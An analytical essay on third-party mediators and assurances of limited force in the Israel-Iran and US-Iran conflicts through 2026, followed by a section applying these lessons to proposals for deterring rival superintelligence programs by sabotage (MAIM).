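Israel's attack on Iran on 26 October 2024 is a closer example of a promise of limited force, because Israel reportedly described the limits before it struck. Iran had fired about 200 ballistic missiles at Israel on 1 October. According to Iran International's *Iran's FM denies notifying US before missile strike on Israel*, Iranian foreign minister Abbas Araghchi said that Iran then told the Americans through the Swiss embassy that its operation was complete. Israel was certain to retaliate, and Iran's nuclear facilities and oil installations both seemed possible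 targets at first.

Axios' *Israel sent message to Iran ahead of attack and warned against response* (2024) reports that Israel used several third parties to tell Iran in general terms what it would and would not hit. Israel also warned of a heavier attack if Iran responded. One source named the Dutch foreign minister, Caspar Veldkamp, as a channel, and Veldkamp wrote publicly that he had spoken to Araghchi and urged restraint. Israeli aircraft then struck air defenses, missile and drone bases, and weapons factories.

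The office of Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, denied the story, saying Israel had given Iran no information about the timing, targets or intensity of the attack, according to Iran International. Ynet's *Iran says informed of Israeli attack hours in advance* reports that Araghchi said Iran had exchanged messages with "various parties" hours beforehand. Netanyahu would not have wanted voters to think he had tipped off an enemy, and Araghchi would have wanted Iran to look prepared. The Axios account is still plausible because it rests on three sources and fits what Israel did.

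If the messages were real, they described a limit that Iran had already said it might accept. Institute for the Study of War's *Iran Update, October 25, 2024* (2024) cites Iranian officials as saying that Tehran might not retaliate if Israel hit only military targets and spared energy sites, nuclear sites and senior officials. The messengers did not set this limit. Veldkamp could pass on a description of the targets, but only the United States, as Israel's patron, could do much to change them. ABC News' *Israel attacks Iran in series of pre-dawn airstrikes targeting military infrastructure* reports that in mid-October the Biden administration won assurances from Israel about its targets. The same week, the United States sent Israel an advanced missile-defense battery with about 100 American soldiers to operate it.

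Iran called the damage limited and reserved the right to respond "at the appropriate time". Khamenei later threatened "a crushing response". At about the same time, according to The Times of Israel, the Americans warned Tehran that they would not be able to hold Israel back again or ensure that its next attack was as carefully targeted. Patrons rarely tell a client's enemy when they can no longer hold the client back. Iran could believe this warning more easily than a promise of permanent restraint, because Washington had no obvious reason to make itself look weak.

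Iran did not attack Israel again in 2024. It may have believed that Israel was finished for the time being, but Israel's strike had also destroyed Iran's best air defenses, and its ally Hezbollah was losing a war in Lebanon. The limit was also looser than it seemed. In November Netanyahu told Israel's parliament that the strike had hit part of Iran's nuclear program. The site was reportedly a building at the Parchin military complex that Iran had never declared as nuclear, so Iran could not easily complain that Israel had broken the limit without admitting the building's purpose.

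### Oman and the nuclear deal

Oman's ruler, Sultan Qaboos, was on good terms with both Washington and Tehran, and had been offering to arrange talks since 2009. His government first proved useful by helping to free three American hikers whom Iran had arrested as spies, the last two of whom went home in 2011. The releases showed the Americans that Oman's contacts in Tehran could get a decision out of Iran's leaders.

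American and Iranian officials met secretly in Oman in July 2012. William Burns, the deputy secretary of state, led a more senior American team there in March 2013. He indicated that the United States might accept some uranium enrichment in Iran under strict limits, which earlier American governments had refused to consider. After Iran elected Hassan Rouhani president that June, the secret talks produced much of an interim agreement, which Iran and six powers concluded in Geneva in November.

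Oman carried messages, provided a meeting place and told each side that the other was serious. It comes close to Kydd's honest broker, since it wanted a lasting deal between its neighbor Iran and its protector, the United States, and expected to mediate again. Secrecy also kept potential spoilers in Congress, Israel and Iran's Revolutionary Guards from attacking the talks before they had produced anything to defend. But the talks would probably have failed without the American concession on enrichment, which Oman couldn't have produced.

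Under the final agreement, reached in July 2015, Iran gave up most of its enriched uranium, removed about two-thirds of its centrifuges and accepted intrusive inspections, while the other parties lifted sanctions. In the last chapter of his book, *The True Sources of Coercive Leverage*, Pauly argues that the American side of the bargain became believable partly because the Obama administration separated its nuclear demands from those over missiles and foreign policy, and because Israel decided for the time being not to strike alone. The law that limited Congress's role also helped. He also points out that Iran made this deal after Qaddafi's fall, so Libya's example had not made such bargains impossible.

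The Security Council endorsed the agreement in resolution 2231, which ended the earlier UN sanctions. If any party to the deal complained of a serious breach, the sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted, and any permanent member could veto that vote. This gave the United States strong protection against Iranian cheating, but it did nothing for Iran if the Americans cheated, because the only penalty was sanctions on Iran. Iran's remedy was to stop complying with the deal itself. The agreement also contained no promise that the United States would not attack.

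In May 2018 President Trump withdrew from the nuclear deal and reimposed American sanctions, although UN inspectors had repeatedly found Iran within the deal's limits. Britain, France and Germany tried to save the deal by setting up a company to handle trade with Iran outside the dollar system. The company completed its first transaction, a sale of medical goods, in March 2020. Large European firms had already left Iran because they had far more to lose in the American market. When the United States tried to restore the UN sanctions in August 2020, 13 of the Security Council's 15 members objected that it had lost the right to do so by leaving the deal. The Council still couldn't make the United States lift its own sanctions.

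In 2018, Oman was still on good terms with the United States and Iran, and the Swiss fax link between them still worked. But the new US president wanted a different outcome, and neither Oman nor Switzerland had any means of changing his mind.

### Syria in 2013: a patron brokers disarmament

On 21 August 2013 a sarin attack on suburbs of Damascus killed hundreds of people, or more than 1,400 by the American count. President Obama blamed Bashar al-Assad's government and prepared a strike that he said would be limited. Secretary of State John Kerry called it "unbelievably small". But the British parliament voted against taking part, and Obama asked Congress for approval, which it seemed likely to refuse.

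On 9 September a reporter asked Kerry whether Assad could do anything to avoid an attack. Kerry said Assad could hand over all his chemical weapons within a week, but wasn't about to. Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, proposed the same thing that day, and Syria welcomed the idea. Obama and Vladimir Putin had discussed international control of the weapons a few days earlier, so the proposal wasn't entirely improvised. By 14 September Kerry and Lavrov had agreed in Geneva on a timetable for destroying the weapons.

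Russia could do more here than Algeria or Oman had done for Iran. As Assad's main arms supplier and his protector in the Security Council, it could press him to give up his chemical weapons. It also wanted him to survive, so he had reason to trust its judgment that he would be safer without them. Putin said that the plan would work only if the United States renounced force against Syria. Washington would not, and the Geneva agreement contained no such promise. Assad went ahead anyway, probably because he could see that Obama lacked support at home for a strike and was glad of an alternative.

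The Security Council backed the plan in resolution 2118. If Syria failed to comply, the Council would impose penalties, but only after another vote, which Russia could veto. Syria declared about 1,300 tons of chemicals, and the last of them left the country in June 2014. A few days of limited bombing could not have destroyed nearly as much and might have scattered some of the chemicals.

Syria had not declared all of its chemical weapons. In April 2017 a sarin attack on the town of Khan Shaykhun killed more than 80 people, and the United States fired 59 cruise missiles at a Syrian air base. UN-backed investigators blamed Assad's government for the sarin attack. Russia rejected their findings and vetoed an extension of their mandate. It had helped persuade Assad to disarm when that kept the Americans out of the war, but it would not support evidence against him afterward.

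The United States did not deliberately attack Assad's forces for more than three years after the deal, though the reason may have been Obama's reluctance to fight rather than the deal itself. Assad fled to Moscow in December 2024. Within days Israel said it was bombing suspected chemical weapons sites in Syria to keep extremists from getting the remaining stocks.

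## Mediators and guarantees in the Iran wars of 2025 and 2026

In the spring of 2025, Oman arranged five rounds of talks between the United States and Iran on Iran's nuclear program. President Trump had set a 60-day deadline for a deal. A sixth round was due to open in Muscat, Oman's capital, on 15 June. Israel attacked Iran on 13 June, just after the deadline passed, and Oman's foreign minister, Badr Albusaidi, announced that the meeting would not take place.

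Two Israeli officials told Axios that Trump and his aides had only pretended to oppose an attack, so that Iranians on Israel's target list would not go into hiding. The Americans did not confirm this. Oman had vouched only for the date of the Muscat talks, but if the officials' account is true, the invitation helped the attackers, because Iran was less likely to expect an attack on Friday when it expected to negotiate on Sunday.

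On 20 June 2025 the British, French and German foreign ministers met Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, in Geneva. American bombers struck Iran's nuclear sites two days later.

### June 2025: a ceasefire without a text

Accounts differ on who first asked for a ceasefire. Iran reportedly asked Qatar, Saudi Arabia and Oman early in the war to get Trump to rein in Israel, and offered to be more flexible about its nuclear program in return. By other accounts, Trump turned to Qatar's emir, Sheikh Tamim bin Hamad Al Thani, after Iran's missile attack on Al Udeid, in Qatar. Within hours of the attack, Qatar was talking to Tehran on Washington's behalf.

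Trump announced a ceasefire that evening. Araghchi replied that there was no agreement yet, but that Iran would stop if Israel stopped by 4 a.m. Tehran time. Both sides kept firing into the morning, and each accused the other of breaking the truce. Israeli jets were on their way to retaliate when Trump pressed Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu to call off the strike. Israel bombed a radar installation near Tehran instead of the larger set of targets it had planned.

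Qatar could deliver the offer, but only the United States, as Israel's patron, could get Israel to scale back a raid when its aircraft were already in the air. This is the clearest case in either war of one government restraining another's attack. The United States was hardly a neutral guarantor, though, since it had bombed Iran two days earlier.

The two sides signed no text and appointed nobody to monitor the ceasefire. On 27 June Israel's defense minister, Israel Katz, said it would last only as long as Iran did not try to rebuild its nuclear and missile programs, and Israel would enforce this condition itself. The ceasefire held for eight months.

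### February 2026: an attack between two meetings

Oman tried again in February 2026, while the United States was assembling its largest force in the region since the invasion of Iraq. The third round of talks took place in Geneva on 26 February, and technical experts were to meet in Vienna the following week. On 27 February Albusaidi said on American television that a deal was within reach and that Iran had agreed not to stockpile enriched uranium. Trump said the same day that he was not happy with the negotiations. The United States and Israel attacked the next morning. Their stated aims changed several times in the following weeks.

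Albusaidi said he was dismayed that serious negotiations had again been undermined. It is hard to know how close the deal was. He had heard both sides, but he also wanted to prevent a war near Oman, and a mediator in that position would have sounded hopeful whether or not a deal was close. In any case, he was vouching for Iran's offer and had no way to find out whether Trump would wait for the Vienna talks.

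In both wars, having mediated talks scheduled did not protect Iran from attack. After the second attack, Iranian officials had reason to wonder whether an invitation to talks made an attack more likely. That suspicion harms honest mediators as much as dishonest ones. Oman could have lost Iran's trust, but Araghchi was back there for talks in July.

Oman lost its leading role as a mediator mainly because Iran attacked it. *Mediators worked through threats and strikes to broker the U.S.-Iran deal* (Ahmed, Sewell and colleagues, 2026) explains that Iran attacked both earlier mediators, Oman and Qatar, as it retaliated against Gulf states, many of which host American forces. Iranian drones struck the Omani port of Duqm, and attacks on Qatar's gas plants at Ras Laffan halted production. Qatar said it would not mediate while Iran was attacking it.

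Mediating in another war had already exposed Qatar to attack. In September 2025 Israeli aircraft bombed Doha in an attempt to kill Hamas leaders who were considering an American proposal for a ceasefire in Gaza. Trump then signed an order pledging to treat an armed attack on Qatar as a threat to the United States. The pledge may have discouraged Israel from trying again, but it did not deter Iran in 2026, because Iran was already at war with the United States.

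### What the Security Council and the allies could do

The Security Council could act against Iran but could not order the attackers to stop, because the United States would have vetoed any such resolution. In September 2025, three months after the first war, Britain, France and Germany used the snapback mechanism in resolution 2231 to restore UN sanctions on Iran. On 11 March 2026 the Council voted 13 to none, with Russia and China abstaining, to adopt resolution 2817, which condemned Iran's attacks on the Gulf states and Jordan and demanded that they stop. The resolution did not criticize the American and Israeli attack that had started the war. A Russian draft that called on all sides to stop fighting got only four votes.

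Resolution 2817 gave Iran's neighbors some political backing, and they had a good case, since most had not joined the attack. It also confirmed to Iran that the Council would not protect the country. Russia and China could block resolutions they disliked, and on 7 April they vetoed one on shipping in the Strait of Hormuz. But they could not stop the attack with a veto, because the attackers were not asking the Council for anything.

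Some American allies could refuse the use of their bases. Spain would not let the United States use its bases for the attack, and Trump threatened to cut off trade with Spain. Britain let American aircraft fly from its bases only for what it called a limited defensive purpose, which meant hitting the missiles Iran was firing at its neighbors. These restrictions didn't limit the war itself, because the Americans had aircraft carriers and plenty of other airfields.

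### Pakistan's ceasefire

Pakistan became the main channel once Oman and Qatar could no longer mediate. It had little experience of mediation at this level, but it borders Iran and was on good terms with both governments. Its army chief, Field Marshal Asim Munir, could speak directly to Trump. Ahmed and colleagues report that Pakistani officials relayed messages over a secure system and that staff could be sentenced to life in prison for leaking.

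On 25 March Pakistan delivered a 15-point American proposal to Tehran. Iran rejected it and sent back five demands, including guarantees against another attack by the United States or Israel. On 5 April Pakistan proposed a 45-day truce. Iran rejected it the next day because it wanted a permanent end to the war, and answered with a ten-point plan. On 7 April Trump threatened that "a whole civilization will die tonight" if there was no deal. That night he called Iran's plan "workable" and accepted a two-week ceasefire. AP's *How Trump Went From Threatening Iran’s Annihilation to Agreeing to a 2-Week* (2026) credits intermediaries led by Pakistan with the last-minute effort, and the White House confirmed that China had helped.

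Trump later said he had agreed as a favor to Pakistan, but Washington had reportedly pressed Pakistan to arrange a truce. Trump also had his own reasons to stop, because nearly six weeks of war had closed the Strait of Hormuz and driven up energy prices.

The ceasefire ran into trouble within hours because the mediator and the attackers described it differently. Pakistan's prime minister, Shehbaz Sharif, announced that it covered every front, including Lebanon, where Israel was fighting Hezbollah. Netanyahu said Lebanon was not included, and Trump agreed with him. Israel then launched its heaviest attack of the war on Lebanon, and Iran held up ships in the strait again. Iran had relied on Sharif's word but got a narrower promise than he had announced, because he had either misunderstood the terms or stated what he hoped they were.

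Pakistani sources said they talked Iran out of retaliating that night. Three days later Pakistan hosted the two governments' first high-level talks in years. The Pakistani air force reportedly escorted the Iranian delegation's aircraft to Islamabad, a sensible precaution because the attackers had killed Ali Larijani, who had taken part in the February negotiations. The escort covered only a flight, but it was one of the few guarantees in this war that a third party backed with weapons.

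The talks lasted 21 hours and failed over the nuclear program and control of the strait. Vice President JD Vance went home, and on 13 April the United States began a naval blockade of Iranian ports. Araghchi said the two sides had been "inches away" from a memorandum when the Americans changed their demands. On 21 April Trump extended the ceasefire indefinitely but kept the blockade. Iran could reasonably doubt that this was a ceasefire, since a blockade is a use of force.

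By then, critics on both sides thought Pakistan was biased. An Iranian parliamentary spokesman, Ebrahim Rezaei, called Pakistan a good friend but an unsuitable mediator because it always took Trump's interests into account. This complaint arose from Munir's closeness to Trump, which also made him useful. The American senator Lindsey Graham distrusted Pakistan because of reports that it had sheltered an Iranian military aircraft.

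Even he could not tell Tehran what Washington would do next, since a mediator with excellent access can report an attacker's plans only if the attacker has settled on some. A source familiar with the talks complained in Dawn's *How ‘mistrust’ and ‘vocabulary’ nearly derailed US-Iran peace deal* (2026) that "you never really knew" the American position, and that it could change, while Iranian answers took days.

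### How Qatar helped finish the June memorandum

Qatar joined in mid-May, after talks had stalled for about ten days and both sides had asked for its help. According to Dawn, its conditions were that the ceasefire hold and that nobody attack Qatar. Its negotiators made five quiet trips to Tehran to work through gaps in the Pakistani drafts. On 19 May they flew to Washington and edited the text while telephoning Iranian officials from the White House. Qatar could also give Iran financial assurances, which Pakistan could not offer.

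Regional officials told Ahmed and colleagues that Egypt and Turkey did much to keep Saudi Arabia and other Gulf states from joining the war. Egypt's intelligence chief also opened a channel to the head of Iran's Revolutionary Guards, who was in touch with the new supreme leader, Mojtaba Khamenei. *High-wire diplomacy delivered US-Iran deal but hardest stage lies ahead, sources say* (Sayeed, Mills and colleagues, 2026) describes weeks of late-night calls and competing drafts, with obstacles that changed within days.

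The deal nearly collapsed twice in its last week. On 7 June Israel struck Beirut, Iran fired missiles at Israel, and the United States and Iran began exchanging strikes. *How the US-Iran deal came together* (The News, 2026), relaying a *Financial Times* account, reports that Qatari negotiators were about to fly home from Tehran in the early hours of 11 June, after a day of promising talks, when American jets hit targets in southern Iran. Their plane was stuck on the tarmac. Trump threatened to hit Iran "VERY HARD TONIGHT". Qatar's emir phoned him to say a deal was close, and Trump called off the strikes.

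On 14 June Israel, which was not taking part in the talks, bombed Beirut again, which Iran had described as a red line. Qatari negotiators argued that a response would only help the deal's opponents, and Iran did not retaliate. In exchange, the drafters added a pledge to ensure Lebanon's sovereignty and territorial integrity. Sharif announced the agreement that day. Trump signed it at Versailles on 17 June, and Iran's president, Masoud Pezeshkian, signed it in Tehran.

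### What Iran asked for and what it got

NPR's *Read the full text of Trump's preliminary U.S.-Iran agreement* (2026) contains all 14 paragraphs of the Islamabad memorandum. The table compares them with demands Iran made during the war.

| Iran's demand | The June memorandum |
|---|---|
| Guarantees against another American or Israeli attack | A mutual promise not to start a war or use force, with no guarantor and no penalty |
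| An end to the fighting on all fronts, including Lebanon | A declaration to that effect on behalf of both sides and "their allies", but Israel did not sign |
| At least $500 billion in reparations | A plan, still to be agreed, for at least $300 billion in reconstruction and development |
| Recognition of Iran's control of the Strait of Hormuz | Talks with Oman about running the strait, and free passage for 60 days |
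| An end to sanctions | Immediate waivers for oil sales, with a schedule for lifting sanctions left to the final deal |

Sharif also signed the memorandum, but it gave Pakistan no role in responding to a breach. The two sides agreed to set up a mechanism to monitor compliance but did not name its members. They had 60 days to negotiate a final deal, which a binding Security Council resolution was to endorse. The Council had no role until then, and afterwards the United States could have vetoed any attempt to enforce the resolution against itself.

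The promise not to interfere in each other's internal affairs closely resembled the American pledge in the Algiers declaration of 1981. The older text was stronger in one respect, since it gave Iran a tribunal to complain to.

Chatham House's *The US–Iran memorandum of understanding nods to international law* (2026) finds it unclear whether the memorandum was legally binding, and notes that Trump threatened to attack Iran again as he signed it. Iran, attacked twice in a year, would have "little faith in US commitments". The paper also treats the paragraphs on American forces as a major concession. The United States promised not to send more forces to the region during the negotiations, and to remove those in Iran's "proximity" within 30 days of a final deal. Iran could have checked this withdrawal itself, and a returning fleet would have given it some warning. But the drafters didn't define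 "proximity", and the United States would have withdrawn the forces only after Iran had settled the nuclear questions.

In the meantime, Iran's best protection was that it did not have to start negotiating about its uranium until the United States had begun to lift the blockade, allow oil sales and release frozen funds. It could also still close the strait. Iran had asked for outside guarantees but ended up relying on its own means of retaliation, as a state can when it still has some weapons after a war.

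The United States had similar leverage, because it could reimpose the blockade or let the oil waivers lapse. *Fighting Mars U.S.-Iranian Pledges to End War, Restart Nuclear Talks* (Davenport, 2026) reports that the Treasury's license for Iranian oil sales ran only until 21 August. Each government could punish the other quickly without asking a third party. This made small breaches risky, but it also meant that a quarrel over a single ship could end the whole agreement.

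### Lebanon, the strait and the return to fighting

Israel was the obvious threat to the memorandum. Netanyahu said that it did not bind his country and that Israeli troops would stay in southern Lebanon for as long as necessary. Katz said they would stay "indefinitely", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), and threatened to hit Iran with "great force" if it attacked Israel over Lebanon. The United States had promised peace on a front where its ally was doing the fighting, as it had when it vouched for Israel in Beirut in 1982.

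Violence in Lebanon delayed the next talks by two days. They opened on 21 June at Bürgenstock, near Lucerne, Switzerland, with Pakistan and Qatar as joint mediators. The Jerusalem Post's *Swiss talks put Qatar, Pakistan at the center of US-Iran de-escalation* presents the two as complementary, with Qatar contributing experience and Pakistan contributing military weight and connections in Washington. The negotiators set up a high-level committee and working groups on nuclear issues, sanctions, monitoring and disputes.

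They also agreed on a deconfliction cell for Lebanon, a group that would try to keep incidents there from escalating. Araghchi called deconfliction in Lebanon the first "real test" of the process. Israel was not part of the cell, so the members could pass on complaints about an Israeli air strike but had to rely on the United States to act on them.

Events in the strait did more than events in Lebanon to bring down the agreement. In late June, less than two weeks after the signing, the United States blamed Iran for drone attacks on two ships and bombed Iran in response. The negotiators still met in Doha on 30 June and 1 July. The ceasefire collapsed on 8 July, after Iranian attacks on commercial ships and another exchange of fire. Al-Monitor's *Mediators try to salvage diplomacy after US-Iran strikes* (2026) quotes Trump as declaring it "OVER", although he agreed to continue talks. Araghchi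 insisted that Iran had kept its word. A Qatari delegation was in Iran within days.

The two governments had read the paragraph on the strait differently. Iran thought it had won the right to help decide how ships passed, while the United States thought Iran had agreed to let ships through. A guarantor would have had to decide which reading was correct before punishing either side. It would also have needed to restrain both countries, since by July each accused the other of breaking its promises.

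| Agreement | Third parties | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|
| Ceasefire of 24 June 2025 | Qatar, and the United States as Israel's patron | Eight months |
| Ceasefire of 8 April 2026 | Pakistan, with help from China | Three months, with several exchanges of fire |
| Memorandum of 17 June 2026 | Pakistan and Qatar | Three weeks, with American strikes in the second |

The agreement with the most detailed text lasted the shortest time, though not necessarily because of the detail. The 2025 ceasefire required both sides only to stop shooting, at a time when both wanted to. By June 2026, they also had to share control of a waterway that each could close to the other.

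### The October draft and its guarantors

Low-level fighting continued, and the 60 days for negotiating a final deal ran out in August. Talks at the UN General Assembly in September brought no agreement. On 25 October Qatar gave Iran a new draft. Reuters' *Qatari mediators present Iran with new deal to end the war* (2026) cites an official who described a seven-day timetable in which each side would take a step every day to build confidence. The same official, quoted in Asharq Al-Awsat's *Qatari Mediators Present Iran with New Deal to End the War* (2026), said several countries would act as guarantors.

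Exchanging concessions in small steps makes cheating less tempting. Suppose each side's concessions are worth 70 to the other. If one side delivers everything on the first day, the other gains 70 by taking it and giving nothing back, so a guarantor would have to threaten an expected loss of more than 70. If each side delivers a seventh at a time, a cheater gains only 10, and a much weaker guarantor would be enough. Algeria's escrow account reduced the temptation in a similar way in 1981.

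The hard part would have come on the eighth day, because Iran wanted a promise that the United States and Israel would not attack next year. A port can be reopened or funds released in installments, but such a promise cannot be delivered that way. Its value would have depended on who the guarantors were and what they had agreed to do. Gulf states that depend on American protection could have offered Iran money and sympathy. China could have threatened something the United States would mind losing, but it had shown little wish to take such a risk for Iran.

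Iran was expected to answer by the end of October, and the timetable could have begun days later, but no deal followed. On 9 November, Salem's *US and Iran are quietly negotiating as Middle East remains on edge* (2026) reported that Trump, whose party had just done badly in the midterm elections, was giving his clearest sign yet that diplomacy could avert another major round of fighting. A Qatari official was still hoping for a breakthrough on 1 December, but Naharnet's *Mediator Qatar says efforts ongoing to revive US-Iran talks* (2026) describes an impasse of several months, with American warships escorting merchant ships through a strait that Iran was trying to close.

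### Did the mediators fail?

The mediators may have failed because they had no power. The attackers twice went to war while a mediator had another meeting planned, and American jets bombed Iran in June 2026 while Qatari negotiators were still in Tehran. Oman, Qatar and Pakistan could not impose serious consequences for any of these attacks. Qatar relied on the United States for its defense, so it had more to fear from a quarrel than the Americans did.

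The other reading is that the mediators limited the fighting each time, though they couldn't end the conflict. Iran held its fire on the night of 8 April and again on 14 June, and Trump cancelled a major attack on 11 June. Full-scale war could have resumed on any of those nights. The longest stretch of heavy fighting came in March 2026, when the experienced mediators were under attack and Pakistan was only beginning to mediate.

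Much of the evidence for this second reading comes from the mediators. Pakistani officials and a diplomat briefed on the talks described those nights to reporters, mostly anonymously, and they had reason to make their efforts sound decisive. Trump had also backed away from threats before, so he might have cancelled the June strikes without the emir's call. The lack of mediation in March is also weak evidence, because neither side was ready to stop fighting then, and a mediator in Muscat might have had nothing to do.

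Still, the specific claims are plausible, and in them Iran was easier to restrain than its attackers. On two of the three nights, the mediators were persuading Iran not to retaliate. They could do this with arguments because Iran, the weaker side, had good reasons to avoid another round of fighting. The emir restrained Trump when a deal Trump wanted was days away, but no mediator is known to have stopped an Israeli strike; only Trump did, in June 2025.

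The mediators therefore seem to have shortened several rounds of fighting and may well have saved many lives. Their lack of power better explains why another round always followed. But even a powerful guarantor would have struggled after June 2026, because the two sides no longer agreed on what they had promised.

### Iran looks for a stronger mediator

Some Iranian officials seem to have accepted the first reading. On 4 December the *Telegraph* reported that Iran had asked Jonathan Powell, Britain's national security adviser, to help restart the talks. The newspaper's source, who was close to Iran's national security council, wanted a mediator on America's level that "can pressure them", according to the Jerusalem Post's *Iran asked UK national security adviser to help reopen US peace talks*. The source thought Arab mediators were good but slow, and said Iran had achieved nothing through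 them. Ammon News' *Iran asks Britain to broker peace deal with US*, a longer version of the report, adds that negotiations had nearly collapsed and that attacks in the strait had increased.

Downing Street denied that any such talks with Powell were taking place. The website of Iran's state-run Press TV gave prominence to the denial in *UK rejects report Iran sought its help to mediate talks with US* (2026). Neither government would want to confirm the story, because Iran would look desperate and Britain would find it harder to influence Trump if it seemed to be working for Tehran.

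Britain would be a strange choice if Iran wanted someone to put pressure on the United States. It has a veto in the Security Council and bases the United States likes to use, but in March the Americans managed well enough within the limits Britain set. Powell's advantage is his access to American officials. He was in Washington on 3 December for talks with Trump's negotiators and was due to see Vance the next day. He might learn more about American plans than a Qatari envoy could, though Iran would have to remember that Britain is an American ally, much as Haig was a friend of the British when he warned Argentina in 1982. The same Iranian source also wanted someone to tell the Americans that they were defeated and should accept it. That is an advocate's job, and it would not protect Iran from a third attack.

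Al Bayan's *باكستان وقطر تنقّبان عن اتفاق سريع بين أمريكا وإيران* (2026), a report in an Emirati newspaper on 6 December, says the existing mediators, Pakistan and Qatar, are still seeking a quick agreement between the United States and Iran. It also says that six countries called for de-escalation and that Washington did not rule out contacts with the Revolutionary Guards.

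## What stopping at delay would mean for strikes on an AI program

In September 2025, three months after American bombers hit Iran's nuclear sites, *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) compared its approach to how states might restrain each other's AI programs with the "ongoing US preemption" of Iran's nuclear work. At the time, the June strikes looked like a short operation that had stopped at delaying Iran's nuclear program, but five months after the paper appeared, the United States and Israel were at war with Iran again.

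### A proposal with half an assurance

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, had named the approach Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang was then running the data company Scale AI. Their paper is about superintelligence, AI that is vastly better than people at nearly all mental tasks. A state that had it alone might be able to disarm its rivals, and a state that lost control of it might endanger everyone. Hendrycks and his coauthors expect rivals to sabotage any project that comes close to superintelligence, and if every government can foresee this, none should try to build it.

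The main activity that *Superintelligence Strategy* proposes to deter is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research and design their successors without human help. The paper gives the example of 10,000 copies of an AI researcher, each working at 100 times human speed. Even if this made overall progress only ten times faster, a decade of development would take a year.

Their example of an escalation ladder starts with spying and rises through covert sabotage, open cyberattacks and physical strikes on data centers, the buildings full of chips where companies train and run AI. It ends with threats to things unrelated to AI. They think physical strikes are probably unnecessary.

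MAIM offers a partial assurance. A country that only runs ordinary AI services should be safe from attack, and inspections could confirm that it does nothing more. Rivals would agree on the escalation ladder in advance, so that nobody mistook a cyberattack for the start of a war, and would build large data centers far from cities. But the plan doesn't cover how an attack would end. The attacker doesn't promise to stay on a low rung or not to return the following year, and no third party guarantees its restraint. Data center inspections would also reveal nothing about the other side's war plans.

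Hendrycks and Khoja don't expect rivals to trust each other's promises. They write that Russia would take no comfort from American assurances that superintelligence would serve only peaceful purposes. A government that distrustful would probably also doubt a promise to limit a strike. They also argue that sabotage can deter even if nobody knows who did it. But an attacker can't promise to stop without admitting to the attack, at least privately.

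### The critics and the replies

Progress toward superintelligence is gradual and so harder to recognize than a nuclear launch. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, point out that a country could advance in small steps, none of which seemed worth a war. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a recursion is a usable red line, and that vague lines can deter as well. The United States has never said exactly how destructive a cyberattack would have to be to bring a nuclear response, and its rivals seem reluctant to test that threshold.

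A vague line is more useful for a threat than for an assurance. It may make a government stay well back, but a government that wants to be safe needs to know what it is allowed to do. The proposed line may already be blurring, as Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, think that the early stages of AI speeding up its own development are arguably visible in the work of AI coding agents.

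David Abecassis argues in *Refining MAIM*, an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, that a recursion would also come too late to serve as the line for a strike, because it might produce superintelligence before a rival could respond. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections expect a recursion to take months to years. If Abecassis is right, attackers would have to act earlier, against work that the target could truthfully call ordinary. He would draw the line at making advanced chips or concentrating them in data centers, which outsiders can see more easily.

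The attacker may also misread what it sees. Arnold (2025), in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, imagines American officials watching China stockpile chips for a national cloud service and wrongly concluding that it is racing ahead. Officials could also underestimate China's progress. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that surprised senior American officials, partly because it had needed much less computing infrastructure than its American rivals. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that any AI race would have this problem and that inspections would reduce it. Abecassis considers this circular, because a state would threaten sabotage to win inspections but would need the inspections to know when to carry out the threat. For the target, a false alarm is worse than a vague line, because even full compliance might not keep it safe.

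The critics also doubt that sabotage can hold a program back for long. Wildeford and Delaney note that a country can rebuild data centers and move its work elsewhere. In tabletop exercises that Abecassis watched, the American and Chinese players often sabotaged each other, which slowed both programs but stopped neither. He concludes that delay is too weak a threat against a state that expects to win lasting dominance, so the attacker would have to threaten targets outside AI. That gives an attacker a reason not to promise to stop at delay, which is Pauly's assurance dilemma again.

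Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND raised another objection, which Hendrycks and Khoja quote. A state that halts its AI program loses about as much as one whose program is destroyed, so the threat gives it little reason to halt. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM can be useful even if it doesn't stop a determined rival. It could make racing more expensive, push the rival toward less dangerous methods, and gain some years to arrange something more stable. The objection is weaker if a state that complies can keep its ordinary AI industry, but the state would have to believe that the attacker would leave that industry alone.

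Nobody knows whether a nuclear-armed state would attack another's AI program. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war over an apparently harmless activity, though they note the United States risked nuclear war over Cuba in 1962. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, doubts that either country could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other without using nuclear weapons, and warns of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

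In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney roughly estimates a 70 percent chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if only the United States had superintelligence. If China did expect this, he thinks it 60 percent likely that it would set American development back by at least six months, and then 60 percent likely that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. By his estimates, the chance of all three is about 25 percent.

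### How long a delay would last

Epoch AI, a research group, reported in October 2026 that the computing capacity of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If one program's computing power grew at that rate and an attack destroyed half of it, the program would be back to its old size in about nine months. This calculation applies a growth figure for worldwide chip sales to a single program and is not a forecast.

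How long a strike would delay an AI program depends on whether it also disrupts the supply of new chips. If it does, the program may have to resume growing from whatever chips are left. Otherwise, the chips already on order arrive on schedule and replace the lost ones sooner.

| Computing power lost | Time to regain the old size if growth resumes from what is left | Time to regain it if new chips arrive as planned |
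|---|---|---|
| 25% | 4 months | 3 months |
| 50% | 9 months | 5 months |
| 75% | 18 months | 7 months |
| 90% | 30 months | 8 months |

An AI program that regains the size it had before a strike is still behind its original schedule. If it loses half its computing power and growth resumes from what is left, it stays nine months behind permanently. If new chips still arrive as planned, it is only about three months behind after a year and one month behind after two.

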